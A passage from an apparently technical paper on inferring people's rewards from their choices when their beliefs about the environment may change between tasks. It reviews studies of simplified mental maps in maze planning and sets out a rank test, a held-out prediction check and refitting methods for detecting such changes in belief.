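Even someone who knows the environment perfectly may not plan with all of it. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, model a person in a maze who leaves some obstacles out of the plan. Each obstacle i has a function φ_i(s'|s,a) that rules out moving into it, and the person plans with the table

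P_c(s'|s,a) ∝ Π_(i in c) φ_i(s'|s,a),

where c is the set of effects they take into account. The best set maximises how well the resulting plan works in the real maze, minus the number of effects in the set. The states, actions and rewards stay the same, and the table depends on the start and the goal.

In the first experiment, 161 people each solved 12 mazes with seven movable obstacles and then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. The model predicted these ratings. It also predicted which obstacles people remembered in mazes where some important obstacles lay far from the best route. In control experiments, new people either looked at the same patterns for the same length of time or followed a trail along an earlier participant's path, without planning. The model still helped explain the planners' memories after the researchers accounted for these controls. In another version,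 people had to uncover obstacles with the mouse, and they tended to uncover those in the model's set.

The person plans with the simplified table, so the premise of one level of detail fails. The resulting error is probably limited, because a good simplification leaves out only what hardly affects the plan for the current goal. An analyst who assumes the full maze will then be wrong mostly about places the person has no reason to visit. The experiments also changed both the obstacles and the goal from maze to maze, so no participant pursued two goals in the same maze. The model implies that people would use two tables in that case, but the experiments did not test this.

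In *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues (2026) reanalysed these data and ran a new experiment with eye tracking. People's awareness of an obstacle rose with their awareness of its nearest neighbours, so they tended to include irrelevant obstacles in their plans if these stood beside relevant ones. The strength of this effect varied considerably between people, which is a reason to be cautious about fitting one belief to several players, as the Lunar Lander study did.

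Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, suggest that people don't choose a simplification in advance. They imagine moving along a route and add an obstacle when they are about to run into it. In the two experiments where people uncovered obstacles with the mouse, this model's predictions correlated with behaviour at 0.88 and 0.95, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for the model of Ho and colleagues. If two routes look equally good and one is blocked further on, the person includes the block only if they tried that route first. The believed table can therefore differ between two attempts at the same task.

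*Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning* (2023) gives some support for assuming one shared belief. It explains people's mental rigidity partly by the effort of switching between representations. To avoid that effort, someone may keep the same simplification through several tasks in a row, though which one they keep will depend on the order of the tasks.

### The rank test

An analyst can also look for changes in belief in the person's own choices. Pick a reference action b and subtract the known reward difference from the log-odds of every other action:

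x_i(s,a) = log π_i(a|s) − log π_i(b|s) − [r_i(s,a) − r_i(s,b)].

By the equation for soft-optimal choice, this equals γ((P_a − P_b)V_i)(s). Put the numbers for task i, over all states and all actions except b, into one column, and place the columns of the N tasks side by side. The resulting matrix X has |S|(|A| − 1) rows and factors as

X = γ D V,

where D stacks the matrices P_a − P_b and V has one value function per column. Every row of D sums to zero, so D sends constant functions to zero and has rank at most |S| − 1. Under one shared belief, X therefore has rank at most |S| − 1, however many tasks there are. If the belief changes with the task, each column has its own D and the bound no longer holds.

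The test requires no anchor action and no value for the discount. If the rewards depend only on the state, the reward differences between actions vanish, so the analyst need not know the rewards either. In that case, a different discount or more choice noise in one task only rescales that task's column or changes it within the range of D, so neither can cause a false alarm. If the rewards depend on the action, a wrong noise scale can cause a false alarm. An unmodelled dislike of a button can too, but if the dislike is the same in every task, it adds the same vector to every column and raises the bound by only one.

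A matrix with N columns has rank at most N, so with |S| − 1 tasks or fewer, the test passes whatever the person believes. The seven-by-seven grid has 49 states, so the test can fail only with at least 49 tasks, which is the number of possible targets in the experiment by Reddy and colleagues.

A belief with fewer parameters can be tested with fewer tasks. Suppose each of four buttons sends the cart to a fixed place, or a fixed mixture of places, whichever of a building's 49 rooms it starts in. Then D has only three different rows, the bound is 3, and four tasks are enough for the test. Other restrictions reduce the number of tasks needed without lowering the rank. If the person expects every grid move to end in a neighbouring cell or the same one, four suitable tasks and an anchor move can determine the belief, so a fifth task can contradict it. The analyst then checks the fit of the restricted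 model instead of the rank of X.

### What sampling noise does to the test

Estimated frequencies are never exact, and even small errors give X full rank. The analyst can instead test whether X's smallest singular value, which measures how far X is from a matrix of lower rank, is larger than noise alone would produce. To do so, the analyst can fit the best shared belief, simulate many records of the same length from it, and compare X's smallest singular value with the values from the simulated records.

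In the two rooms, take the person who thinks the cart tends to stay. One task pays 1 per step in room 1 and another pays 1 per step in room 2. In the second task, the person may keep the same belief or may think that button 1 keeps the cart in room 1 only 80 percent of the time instead of 90:

| Log-odds of button 1 | Room 1 pays | Room 2 pays, same belief | Room 2 pays, changed belief |
|---|---|---|---|
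| In room 1 | 0.56 | −0.56 | −0.40 |
| In room 2 | 0.56 | −0.56 | −0.53 |

If the belief is the same across tasks, the two columns are proportional and the determinant is zero, whereas with the changed belief the determinant is −0.075. After 1,000 presses in each room in each task, the standard error of the determinant is 0.068, so a test at the 5 percent level would detect the change about one time in five. Detecting it four times in five would take about 6,400 presses per room and task.

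The check is harder in larger worlds because neighbouring states have similar values, which makes many singular values of X small even when every task is different. On the grid, the analyst would have to distinguish a rank of 48 from a rank of 49, when noise may already hide all but the first few singular values.

### Predicting a task the analyst held back

Another check is to leave out one known-reward task, fit the belief to the others, and predict the person's choices in the one left out. If the remaining tasks include |S| − 1 sufficiently different ones, they determine the whole policy in the left-out task. The check is therefore stricter than the rank test, which leaves each value function free. Suppose the person in the example thought button 1 was half as effective in both rooms during the left-out task. The log-odds would be −0.28 in both rooms, so the columns would still be proportional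 and the rank test would pass, but the predicted log-odds would be −0.56. Detecting the changed belief in the table takes about 2,600 presses per room and task with this check, compared with 6,400 with the rank test.

A bad prediction could mean that the person's belief differs between tasks, but a change in the discount, the noise or the planning method would also produce one. With fewer than |S| − 1 training tasks, the prediction also depends on the prior the analyst used to choose among beliefs, so it may be wrong only because there was too little evidence.

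The analyst needs benchmarks for the prediction. Smith and colleagues, for example, compared the correlation between catching and drawing (0.17) with the correlation between repeated catches (0.52). Here, the upper benchmark is a model fitted to part of the held-out task and tested on the rest, and the lower benchmark is a model that assumes the person believes the real dynamics. If the shared belief predicts the held-out task no better than the lower benchmark, assuming it has not improved the prediction.

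A model can predict behavior well and still infer the wrong rewards. In their review of route-choice models, *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) argue that held-out records test prediction for the people and networks already in the data, but that checking whether a method recovers rewards requires interventions or known true values. If the reward in one task is known, the analyst can set it aside, infer the reward using the belief learned from the other tasks, and compare the two. In the example, an analyst who assumes that the person cares only about rooms would infer that room 2 is worth about 0.83 more per step, instead of the true 1. The analyst should expect the same error in a target task if people pursue assigned goals the same way they pursue their own.

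### Refitting by task and by session

When prediction fails, refitting can help find out why. The analyst fits one belief to all the data, then one to each task, then one to each session. Adding beliefs never worsens the fit, so an improvement is evidence for separate beliefs only if it exceeds what chance would give. With enough data, each unnecessary parameter that affects choices raises the log-likelihood by about half a unit on average.

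If the belief differs between sessions but not between tasks within a session, the person is probably learning. If it differs between tasks in the same way in every session, they have separate memories or simplifications for different goals. This comparison requires each task to appear in more than one session. If a player always does task 1 on Monday and task 2 on Tuesday, the effects of practice and goal can't be separated. Experiments by Heald and colleagues suggest repeating the cues as well, because the belief people express depends on what they see before they move.

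Comparing the refitted tables directly is unreliable, because two fits to identical behaviour can return different members of the family that the matrix M generates. The analyst should instead compare the choices that the two tables predict in the same set of tasks, or hold the same anchor action fixed in both fits.

### A common belief with small deviations

If the belief varies a little, the analyst need not choose between one table and many. Each task can have its own table,

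P_a^i = P_a + E_a^i,

with a penalty on the size of the deviation E_a^i, whose rows sum to zero. A very large penalty brings back the shared-belief assumption and no penalty gives every task a free table. The analyst can set the strength by trying several values and keeping the one that best predicts held-out tasks.

If the belief can vary between tasks, the analyst needs more tasks to estimate it. In the two rooms, suppose the believed effect of button 1 averages 0.4 and varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.05. In each task, 1,000 presses per room give an estimate of the effect with an error of about 0.05. If the belief were exactly the same in every task, four tasks would reduce the error to 0.025, and more presses would keep reducing it toward zero. With the variation, four tasks give the average belief with an error of 0.035, and more presses cannot bring that below 0.025.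 Four tasks also give only a rough estimate of how much the belief varies, with an error of about 40 percent even if the presses are unlimited.

For a known-reward task in this example, the best estimate lies halfway between that task's own measurement and the common average. A target task has no such measurement, because its reward is unknown and the belief's deviation from the average can't be inferred from the choices. The analyst has to use the average and allow for an error of about 0.06 in the believed effect, which makes the inferred difference in value between the rooms uncertain by about 15 percent. Partial sharing thus gives the analyst an error bar for the target task but doesn't correct the inferred reward.

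If the deviations are completely free, the tasks no longer inform each other, so the known-reward tasks don't help determine which table to use in the target task, where any table fits. On the grid, each task then adds far more unknown numbers than choice frequencies. The degenerate belief that every action leads to the best state becomes possible again, in a separate version for each target. A weak penalty on the deviations only hides these problems, because the penalty alone determines the answer wherever the data don't.

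Deviations with a known structure leave much less to estimate. If the person mixes two memories, as in the model of Heald and colleagues, each task adds one weight and no new table. If they leave obstacles out of the plan, there are only 128 possible tables for a maze with seven obstacles. The model of Ho and colleagues predicts the table from the goal. For each candidate reward, the analyst could work out which obstacles a person with that reward would consider, compute the resulting choices, and compare them with the recorded ones. The full map and the rule for simplifying it then stay the same across tasks. Inferring the reward correctly depends on having the right rule, and the model of Chen and colleagues already gives a different answer when two routes look equally good.
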